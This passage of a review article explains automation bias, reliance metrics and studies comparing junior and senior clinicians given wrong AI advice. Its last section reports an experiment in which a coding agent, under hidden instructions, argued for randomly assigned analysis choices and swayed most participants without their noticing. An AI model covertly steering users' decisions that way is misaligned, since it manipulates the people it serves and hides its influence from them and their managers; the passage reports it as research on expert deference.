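# Operator expertise and automation bias: how confidence indicators, claim flags and required acknowledgement affect junior and senior analysts

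## What are automation bias, reliance and expertise, and how are they measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output when it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Psychologists described it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and researchers have since studied it in medicine and, more recently, among people who work with AI. One question is whether experience protects against it, so that a senior analyst makes fewer of these mistakes than a junior one who sees the same output.

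Suppose a junior analyst with six months' experience and a senior analyst with twelve years' experience open the same alert in a company's security team. According to an AI summary of the logs, the alert is harmless because an unusual night-time login came through the company's VPN, the encrypted connection that staff use from home. But the logs show that the login came from an address outside the VPN, and that someone logged in to a second account from the same address a few minutes later. The junior analyst reads the summary and closes the alert. The senior analyst checks the address, spots the mistake and escalates the first login, but she never looks for a second account because the summary did not mention one.

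The junior analyst acted on wrong advice from the system, which is a commission error. Both analysts missed a problem because the system did not report it, which is an omission error. The case is invented, so it can't show which of the two would err more often in practice.

### Origins in aviation

Both error types come from aviation psychology, particularly the work of Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka with NASA's Ames Research Center. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues already used the term "automation bias" and looked for countermeasures. In a later experiment with pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, which have electronic displays in place of dials, they traced both kinds of error to the same mental shortcut, in which people use the automated prompt as a substitute for looking and checking for themselves.

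*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on that collaboration, describes a laboratory study that indicates the size of the effect. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and for six others it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and only one of them followed none.

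In the same experiment, students with the aid did better overall despite the new errors, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it. They guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they followed it even though they underestimated its accuracy. However, the task was simplified, and the experiment had no experienced group to compare the students with.

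Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, searched several research fields with a focus on healthcare and kept 74 studies out of 13,821 papers. They found that several factors alter the bias, including experience of the specific task, trust, confidence, workload and time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which assesses the risks of general-purpose AI, now lists automation bias among the risks to human autonomy. In one experiment it cites, 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

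### Reliance, over-reliance and under-reliance

Most recent experiments measure reliance, meaning what a person does with the advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes reliance, which is an action, from trust, which is an attitude. An analyst can distrust a tool and still follow its advice because little time is left in the shift, so questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for a record of decisions.

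For a single piece of advice there are four possibilities:

| | Analyst accepts the advice | Analyst rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the two failures to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called them misuse and disuse. Some authors call under-reliance "algorithm aversion". Over-reliance overlaps heavily with the commission errors in the aviation studies. Automation bias is a broader term because it also includes omission errors, where there was no advice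 to accept.

Analysts can rely on an AI appropriately only if they can tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues separate systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random ones, which show no pattern. If every error were random and undetectable, analysts would gain nothing by judging case by case. They would do best to always follow the AI if it was more accurate than they were on average, and never follow it if it was less accurate. In the alert example, the logs were one click away, so the junior analyst could have detected the error, and it makes sense to call the decision over-reliance.

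AI-written text is harder to place in the table than a yes-or-no recommendation because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a language model's output can be partly correct. If an analyst accepts a summary with nine true statements and one false one, a researcher who scores each statement will record nine cases of appropriate reliance and one of over-reliance, while a researcher who scores the summary as a whole will record a single case of over-reliance.

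### The usual experiment

In most experiments on reliance, the participant looks at a case and gives a first answer, then sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the participant as the judge. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and 20 of them used this sequence.

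An analyst who ends up agreeing with wrong advice may have been persuaded by it, or may have held the same wrong view from the start. Her first answer, given before she sees the advice, is needed to tell which happened. Schemmer and colleagues therefore exclude every case in which the first answer already matches the advice, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows the same rule.

For experiments that do not record participants' answers before they see the AI's advice, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates acceptance by comparison with a control group that saw no advice. If 40% of the control group disagree with the AI on a case but only 10% of the advised group do, disagreement is three quarters lower, so estimated acceptance is 75%. This is a group average and cannot identify which individuals changed their minds.

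Having people answer before they see the AI's advice also has drawbacks. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that people form their own prediction and also consult the AI, partly so that nobody in the experiment anchors on the advice alone. But the junior analyst did exactly that when he read the summary and closed the alert. An experiment that makes everyone answer first may therefore understate automation bias in workplaces where the AI output comes first. It also reveals little about omission errors, because the AI gives advice on every case. Measuring those errors requires something like Skitka's design, which includes events that the system does not announce and a group that works without the system.

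### The formulas, and why the denominator matters

When a decision has two options, such as "malicious" or "harmless", the analyst's first answer, the AI's advice and the analyst's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible sequences. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, label each sequence with three digits in that order, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. So n100 is the number of cases in which the analyst was right at first, the AI was wrong, and the analyst's final answer was wrong.

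The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the analyst moved to the AI's answer:

switching rate = (n011 + n100) / (n011 + n010 + n100 + n101)

The share of wrong advice followed counts every final answer that matches wrong advice, whatever the analyst thought at first:

wrong advice followed = (n000 + n100) / (n000 + n001 + n100 + n101)

A stricter version takes only the cases in which the analyst was right to begin with:

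correct answers overturned = n100 / (n100 + n101)

One minus this last figure is what Schemmer and colleagues call relative self-reliance. Its counterpart for right advice, relative AI reliance, is n011 / (n011 + n010).

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a junior and a senior analyst review the same 100 alerts, with AI advice that is right on 80 and wrong on 20. Neither analyst ever changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

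| History of the case | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Right first, right advice, right at the end (n111) | 50 | 70 |
| Wrong first, right advice, right at the end (n011) | 24 | 8 |
| Wrong first, right advice, wrong at the end (n010) | 6 | 2 |
| Right first, wrong advice, wrong at the end (n100) | 5 | 9 |
| Right first, wrong advice, right at the end (n101) | 5 | 9 |
| Wrong first, wrong advice, wrong at the end (n000) | 10 | 2 |

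The same decisions give these results:

| Measure | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agree with the AI, out of all cases | 89% | 89% |
| Switching rate | 29 of 40 = 73% | 17 of 28 = 61% |
| Wrong advice followed | 15 of 20 = 75% | 11 of 20 = 55% |
| Correct answers overturned, out of correct first answers that met wrong advice | 5 of 10 = 50% | 9 of 18 = 50% |
| Correct answers overturned, out of all cases | 5 of 100 = 5% | 9 of 100 = 9% |

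Depending on the row, the junior analyst is more biased, the two are equally biased, or the senior analyst is more biased. The expertise gap is the difference between junior and senior analysts on a particular measure, so it is undefined until that measure is stated.

In this example, both analysts respond to advice in the same way. Each gives up half of the correct answers that the AI contradicts and accepts 80% of the advice that would correct a wrong answer. They differ only in how often their first answers were right. The junior analyst follows more wrong advice because he had more often made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice. The senior analyst loses more correct answers because he had more to lose. The gap in switching rates also comes from the first answers. The AI was right in more of the junior's disagreements with it, and both analysts switch more often when the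 AI is right. Campagner and colleagues criticize the switching rate because it does not distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse.

The stricter measure seems the fairest test of susceptibility, but it rests on few cases (ten for the junior analyst here), and Campagner and colleagues note that such rates tend to have wider confidence intervals. The two analysts are also measured on different sets of cases. The alerts a junior analyst gets right at first are probably the easier ones, where wrong advice should be easier to resist, so equal rates could still hide a difference on hard alerts.

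Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice overturned an initially correct assessment. This is a rate per case, like the bottom row of the table, so it is not directly comparable with another study's rate per piece of wrong advice.

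For numerical estimates like these, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice is the change in a person's estimate divided by the difference between the advice and their first estimate. An expert who starts at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 40% has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the expert adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it measures only how much the advice influenced the expert, not whether the advice was good.

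### Four meanings of expertise

The word "expertise" covers at least four things in these studies, and one person can be high on one and low on another.

The simplest measure of expertise is years in the job, or a stand-in such as professional grade. Campagner and colleagues, for instance, drew on four medical studies with 330 practitioners, from trainees to sub-specialists. Years are easy to record, but they are only a proxy for skill, which can be measured by how well someone does the task without help. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) uses this second measure and analyses participants of high and low task ability separately, so someone with no professional background can be in the high-ability group.

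A third meaning of expertise is knowledge of AI. A radiologist with thirty years' practice may know less than a new graduate about where an image classifier tends to fail. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) treat AI literacy and professional expertise as separate influences on automation bias.

Rosbach and colleagues recorded perceived expertise, or how skilled people believe they are, separately from professional experience. They found that the link between confidence and reliance depended on when confidence was measured. Experts who were more confident while working alone relied less on the AI, whereas those who were more confident during the AI-assisted round relied on it more. Some of the confidence in the assisted round may have come from the advice itself.

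A larger gap in the evidence is the lack of expert participants. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers. Such studies can compare more and less able novices, but they can't show how senior analysts behave.

### The three interface measures

Designers have tried to reduce these errors by changing what the analyst sees or has to do. A confidence indicator is any number, word, colour or statement that tells the user how likely the AI output is to be right. Its usefulness depends partly on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. An unsupported-claim flag marks a statement in AI-written text for which the system found no support in the sources. In the example, it would appear beside the sentence about the VPN. Required acknowledgement is a step, such as a click or a written reason, that the analyst must complete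 before continuing past a warning. Because the summary left out the second account, none of the three would necessarily have led either analyst to it.

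## Do junior analysts follow wrong AI advice more often than senior ones?

In most experiments that gave people of different experience the same wrong advice, juniors followed it more often than seniors. The gap was large in some experiments and small in others, and seniors usually followed some of the wrong advice too. In a few studies, experience gave no protection. Nearly all the evidence comes from doctors and medical students who read scans, photographs or case notes, and most of the groups had eleven people or fewer.

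### The mammography experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

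Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the average mammography experience of each group, which the table combines with the accuracy figures:

| Group | Radiologists | Average mammography experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
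| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the AI's advice was right, the three groups were about equally accurate. On the 12 mammograms where it was wrong, an inexperienced radiologist typically got two or three right and a very experienced one five or six. Dratsch's team had expected wrong suggestions to sway less experienced radiologists but was surprised by the effect on highly experienced ones, he said in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher.

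The very experienced group had only five radiologists. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives a 95% range of 34% to 57% for their accuracy with wrong advice, against 10% to 29% for the inexperienced group and 17% to 33% for the moderately experienced. The very experienced group's advantage is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. Accuracy does not clearly separate the inexperienced radiologists, who had five months' practice, from the moderately experienced, who had 13 months', but a second measure does. When the suggested category was too high, a score for how strongly the radiologists followed it averaged 4.0 for the inexperienced group, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

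The drops may combine help from right advice with harm from wrong advice, and the two can't be separated because the radiologists never read the mammograms without advice. If a radiologist would have scored 60% alone, a fall from 80% to 20% would consist of 20 points of help and 40 points of harm. Each drop also compares different mammograms, and the juniors might have made some of their errors on the 12 mammograms even without advice.

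The simulated system was also unusual in that it made no errors at first, then got 30% of later cases wrong. The perfect start probably made people more trusting, while the frequent errors gave them more chances to become suspicious. Inexperienced radiologists rated the system's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10, although it was actually 76% over all 50 mammograms. The drops are therefore a poor guide to how often radiologists would make mistakes with a real product in a clinic. The ranking of the groups is more reliable, since all three saw the same suggestions.

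### Experiments that also measured people without AI

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, avoided the missing-baseline problem. Nine radiologists searched 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in a brain artery that can burst. They read each scan once alone and once with commercial detection software, on average 45 days apart. The software's errors were real, but Kim and colleagues chose the scans so that the software raised at least one false alarm on half of them.

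For each section of artery, the radiologists gave a rating from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). There were three radiologists at each level of experience, which gave 30 ratings per level for the places where the software raised a false alarm:

| Level | Rated "certainly no aneurysm" without AI | Rated "certainly no aneurysm" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with 6–12 months of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
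| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The residents' certainty fell sharply, while the neuroradiologists' ratings did not change overall. For the same false alarms, the residents recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with AI and 9 times without it.

But a resident who moved from "certainly" to "likely" no aneurysm had become less sure without accepting the false alarm. The residents' specificity, a stricter measure, fell from 81% to 66%, meaning they wrongly reported aneurysms in more patients. That fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). With only three residents, one unusually trusting person could account for much of either result.

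The software missed none of the aneurysms in the scans, so the experiment could not measure omission errors, which can be severe. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Those figures pool all readers, so they can't show whether juniors miss more than seniors.

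*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) has the largest sample. In Sweden, 259 medical students and primary care doctors looked at 21 photographs of eardrums and decided whether each showed an acute infection, fluid behind the eardrum or a normal ear. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities from a fictitious AI that was wrong on three of them.

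| Clinical experience | People | Correct before wrong advice | Correct after wrong advice | Change | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 35% | 17% | −18 points | 58% |
| Up to 5 years | 78 | 40% | 24% | −16 points | 55% |
| 6–10 years | 74 | 42% | 27% | −15 points | 52% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 56% | 36% | −20 points | 47% |

The last column is calculated from an index that Hedman and colleagues call automation bias. Across all participants, wrong advice overturned 174 correct answers and left 148 unchanged. Dividing 174 by 148 gives 1.2, which matches the published index, so the index appears to be the number of correct answers lost for each one kept. The index for the most experienced doctors was 0.9, which means they lost nine correct answers for every ten they kept, or 47%. Wrong advice clearly misled these doctors, though somewhat less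 often than it misled the students. Hedman and colleagues instead concluded that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced group.

This gap is much smaller than in the other two experiments. The most experienced doctors even lost the most accuracy in percentage points, because they started with more correct answers, like the hypothetical senior analyst in the previous section.

With 259 participants, this study is less affected by chance differences between people than the smaller studies. Its weakness is that all its findings about wrong advice come from three photographs. These were also unusually hard, as participants without AI got 41% of them right, compared with 67% of the other 18. Experience might protect people better when the AI makes a mistake that a skilled doctor would find obvious.

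### Comparisons among trainees

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) tested mistakes of that more obvious kind. They used ChatGPT to write 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, which two radiologists checked. Each report had two versions, one with a correct AI estimate of cancer risk and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Twenty radiology residents saw one version of each case, chose a BI-RADS category and recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

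Ten of the residents were early-stage (in their first three years), and the other ten were advanced (in their fourth or fifth year, with a completed breast-imaging rotation). With wrong estimates, the share of correct recommendations fell from 77.3% to 45.3% among early-stage residents and from 90.7% to 89.3% among advanced residents. The difference was largest for malignant cases, where the early-stage residents' share fell from 92% to 48%.

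Dusunceli Atman and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.09 for automation bias in advanced residents compared with early-stage ones (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.30). An odds ratio compares odds rather than percentages, so if early-stage residents followed wrong advice half the time, advanced residents would follow it about 8% of the time, with a confidence interval of 3% to 23%.

The odds ratio may overstate the protective effect of training. The study counted a response as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, and no resident judged the cases without AI. Early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS category only 57.3% of the time even when the AI's advice was right, so some of them probably agreed with wrong estimates because they had made the same mistake on their own. The format may also have helped the advanced residents, because residents read the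 findings in words, next to a risk figure that was often far off, and did not have to interpret an image. The advanced residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the early-stage residents.

This may be why residents resisted wrong advice so well here, when fully trained specialists in the mammography experiment did not. The studies also define "senior" differently. A fourth-year resident counts as advanced in this study, but would rank below the board-certified radiologists whom Kim and colleagues placed in their middle group.

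Among the responses in which residents chose the right category despite a wrong AI estimate, 19.4% still followed the AI on what to do next. This suggests that an analyst can classify a finding correctly and still act on wrong advice.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the widest gap, in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, but it is also the least reliable. They asked 21 clinicians, about half of whom had completed their medical training, whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. Each clinician read four sets of real case notes, two of them with software that highlighted relevant behaviours and suggested a conclusion. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees made the right decision 0% of the time and trained clinicians 67%.

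Those percentages come from ten decisions, four by trainees and six by trained clinicians. Four of the ten were right, all by trained clinicians. If the four right answers were spread at random across the ten decisions, the trainees would have none of them about one time in 14. One of the two cases with a wrong suggestion was also flawed, because the notes still contained a sentence that gave away the diagnosis of autism. Four of the six clinicians who saw that case with the software still got it wrong, but so did three of the six who saw it without. The result agrees with the other experiments but adds little evidence.

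### Seniors also take less of the right advice

A person who ignores the AI more often will follow less wrong advice, even if they are no better at spotting it. A pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues suggests that something like this explains part of the gap. In it, 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. Their average weight of advice, in a version limited to values from 0 to 1, was 0.51 across right and wrong advice together. It fell by about 0.06 with each step up the four experience bands, or roughly 0.18 between experts with under five years and those with over 15.

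The 7% rate of automation bias in that experiment is 38 of 560 assessments made with AI. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to fix a wrong assessment. Some of the changes in both counts would have happened without AI, because the experts made their two estimates at least two weeks apart. The 7% is also an average over all the experts, so it does not show whether the less experienced ones made more of these errors.

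The AI was a working system with realistic faults, highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest. But only two of the 28 experts had less than five years' experience, and 15 had more than 15 years. The link between experience and reliance therefore comes mostly from differences among people other studies would call senior.

### What juniors gain when the advice is right

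Juniors often improve more than seniors when the AI is right. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 studies in which doctors looked for cancer on scans with and without AI. Thirteen of them allowed a comparison by years of experience. The table shows the pooled share of cancers that readers found, and how much the AI reduced the share they missed:

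| Experience | Found without AI | Found with AI | Gain | Reduction in missed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 62% | 77% | 15 points | 39% |
| 5–9 years | 63% | 77% | 14 points | 38% |
| 10 years or more | 77% | 85% | 8 points | 35% |

With AI, readers with under five years' experience found as many cancers as readers with ten or more years found without it. The less experienced readers' detection rate rose almost twice as many percentage points, but they had also missed more cancers without AI. As a share of those missed cancers, the benefit was nearly the same at every experience level. So juniors may gain more mainly because they have more errors to correct.

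The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 77% for the least experienced readers without AI. Zhao and colleagues also warn that many studies had only one reader at a given level, and that doctors often did the AI-assisted reading second, when they might remember the scans. The figures average over each system's right and wrong outputs, so they measure the overall benefit of using the AI.

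Juniors gained more than seniors from AI in some experiments but not all. In the aneurysm study, residents found 69% of aneurysms alone and 100% with the software, while neuroradiologists went from 94% to 97%. But when the fictitious AI in the eardrum study was right, students improved by 14 points and the most experienced doctors by 16. Trainees in the autism study barely benefited. They were right 69% of the time with a correct suggestion and 65% without the software.

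The evidence that AI improves diagnosis is still stronger overall than the evidence that it does harm. Sánchez's review, *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), found randomised trials that showed better detection, including one with 105,934 women in breast screening. The evidence that relying on AI makes doctors worse came from single studies or weaker designs, which in his view do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

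Whether a junior is better off with the AI depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong in practice. Kim and colleagues estimate that if 2% of patients have an aneurysm, typical detection software would raise a false alarm on about 16% of scans, and only one alert in nine would be real. If residents behaved as they did in the experiment, they would recommend roughly 65 more MRIs and find about five more aneurysms per 1,000 scans. The software would make little difference to the neuroradiologists' results.

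## What mistakes do experienced analysts make with AI advice?

A senior analyst who mostly ignores an AI will avoid many of its errors, but will also lose the benefit of its correct advice. Several experiments with experienced people show this loss. In others, experts followed wrong advice about as readily as everyone else. In a trial from October 2026, analysts let an AI settle questions that had no single right answer, a problem that error rates can't measure.

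### Rejecting advice that is right

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) asked 22 endoscopists (doctors who examine the gut with a camera) to look for early cancer or precancerous changes in 96 videos of the condition, with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. Four counted as experts and averaged 15 years in practice. The other 18 were classed as non-experts but averaged 10 years, so "non-expert" does not mean junior here.

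The published counts cover 1,034 pairs of diagnoses, one made without the AI and one with it. They give these rates:

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 201 of 282 (71%) | 509 of 752 (68%) |
| Right with AI | 208 of 282 (74%) | 562 of 752 (75%) |
| Stayed wrong, out of wrong diagnoses that right advice contradicted | 41 of 57 (72%) | 113 of 183 (62%) |
| Became wrong, out of right diagnoses that wrong advice contradicted | 5 of 18 (28%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |

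The AI was right in 85% of these cases, so both groups would have done better by always following it. Roser and colleagues estimate that this would have corrected about 16% of the diagnoses. But it would also have introduced errors in the 5% that the doctors got right when the AI was wrong, for a net gain of about 11 percentage points.

The experts held on to wrong diagnoses somewhat more often than the non-experts. With only four experts, that ten-point difference could easily be chance.

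Roser and colleagues base their case for "algorithm aversion" among experts on a different comparison, in which experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one when the AI was right (p = 0.042). The p-value appears to come from the changes doctors made when the AI was right. Of the experts' 21 changes, 5 were for the worse, compared with 6 of the non-experts' 76. An exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.06. It is also unclear whether the doctors who changed to an incorrect diagnosis were rejecting the AI's advice. Their diagnosis without the AI had matched the AI's, and some may have judged the same video differently on another viewing.

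A study of a quiz tournament covers more decisions, but it had no novices to compare with the experts. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 players with between one and more than seven years of competitive experience. The players formed nine teams, and each team chose two AI systems as teammates from a pool of 16. On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer without help, then saw both AI systems' answers, explanations and confidence scores before giving a final answer.

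Over 1,440 such decisions, the teams' accuracy rose from 43% at first to 82% at the end. They under-relied on AI more often than they over-relied on it. In 3.9% of opportunities they were wrong and failed to adopt a correct AI answer, while in 1.7% they gave up a correct answer for an incorrect AI answer.

Both rates are low partly because they include cases that show little about how experts treat advice that contradicts them. In about half the decisions, the team had no answer or little confidence in its answer, and it then took an AI answer 96% of the time. The 1.7% is a share of all correct first answers, including those that the AI systems agreed with. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned more than 10% of their correct answers.

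Under-reliance was much worse when one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one. In those cases, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. An analyst who consults two tools could make the same mistake by treating the tool that agrees with her as confirmation and discounting the other.

Gor and colleagues write that highly skilled teams were especially prone to this. But overall, a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI. Middling teams struck the best balance, while one strong team relied on AI too little and one weak team relied on it too much. In another part of the game, an AI teammate could answer for the team unless the players muted it. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost points its AI teammates would have won. These examples are suggestive,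 but nine teams are too few to establish a pattern.

Practice with the AI systems seems to have helped. When the two systems disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% of the time later. So a quiz expert could still have a lot to learn about when to believe a particular AI.

In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues had 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians diagnose patient cases with an AI that gave both correct and incorrect advice. From interviews, questionnaires and recordings of the doctors thinking aloud, they identified five decision-making patterns. Wrong diagnoses often came from doctors who did not monitor their own reasoning or the system's reliability closely enough. Some relied on beliefs instead of the patient's data, and others searched the data too superficially.

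That work is weak support for the idea that seniors reject good advice more often than juniors, because it describes how doctors go wrong, and 12 experienced physicians would be a small group for comparing error rates. Jussupow and colleagues do cite earlier research on perceived expertise, rather than measured skill, in which people who saw themselves as experts were overconfident in their own assessments and often rejected a system's advice.

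### Following wrong advice like everyone else

When the AI contradicted a correct diagnosis, experts switched to the wrong one 28% of the time and non-experts 29% (last row of the Barrett's table). Roser and colleagues also found no significant difference in over-reliance.

This does not show that the two groups are equally susceptible. The experts' figure comes from 18 cases and has a rough 95% range of 13% to 51%. Without AI, the experts were also only slightly more accurate than the non-experts, so the two groups differed little in skill. Comparing these experts with first-year trainees might have given a different result.

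An older mammography study by Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues gives a more worrying result. In it, 50 professional readers interpreted mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a scan for the reader to check. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software.

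One likely explanation is omission errors. If the software leaves a subtle cancer unmarked, a reader may take the missing mark as reassurance and look less carefully at that area. This reduces the accuracy of the best readers most, because they are the ones who would have found the cancer on their own.

Six readers are a small group, and luck may explain part of the result. The best six of 50 will usually include some who scored above their normal level, and their scores would tend to fall on another reading even if nothing else changed. The finding is better evidence that skill does not guarantee protection than that skill makes people more vulnerable.

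Jussupow and colleagues cite another mammography study, by Alberdi and colleagues in 2004, in which experienced physicians failed to overrule incorrect advice in 33% to 48% of cases. Some of those physicians might have made the same mistakes without the software, but the range is consistent with the results of the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, who misread just over half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice.

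### Deferring on judgement calls

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. But much of an analyst's work consists of choices that competent people would make differently, such as what to measure or which cases to include. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter when they hand such work to an AI agent, a program that can write and run code over many steps.

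Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested that assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports the results. Participants acted as lead analysts for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service improved productivity, then recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted to see an improvement of about 3% to 4%.

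Each participant worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The work involved five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out with both options for each:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare levels, adjusted for other differences | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
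| Which farms to assess | All members | Farms enrolled in the service |
| How to weight the farms | By production | Every farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, the agent was not allowed to falsify data and had to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants did not know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

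On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without any influence, the figure would have been about 50%, because a coin flip set the agent's option and would match an analyst's own preference half the time. An option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favoured it (86% against 14%). If nobody deliberately chose against the agent, its influence determined about 72% of these decisions. In the other 28%, the analysts would have made the same choice either way, and half of those choices happened to match the coin.

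The effect on the final recommendation was smaller. The agent's preference made a given recommendation 17 percentage points more likely, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the agent also influenced the recommendation through the earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Choosing a different measure or set of farms can change the estimate enough to determine whether the service clears the board's threshold.

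Many participants had probably not formed an opinion before the agent gave one. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions, and that in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched. This was 53 points more than when the agent agreed, so few would have switched without the disagreement.

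### What the analysts said about their choices

Afterwards, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

An analyst who repeats the agent's argument has not necessarily made a mistake. There are few good reasons to measure yield per hectare, and an analyst whom the agent had persuaded would naturally give the reason that persuaded her. Herdağdelen and colleagues do not claim to know whether participants were convinced or just went along. For reviewers, it matters more that participants rarely mentioned the agent, because a manager who read these explanations would usually have no sign that it had shaped the analysis.

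People may also not notice such influence when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave property agents and students listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed the agents, who had seven to nine years' experience on average, as much as the students. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement.

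### Did experience make a difference?

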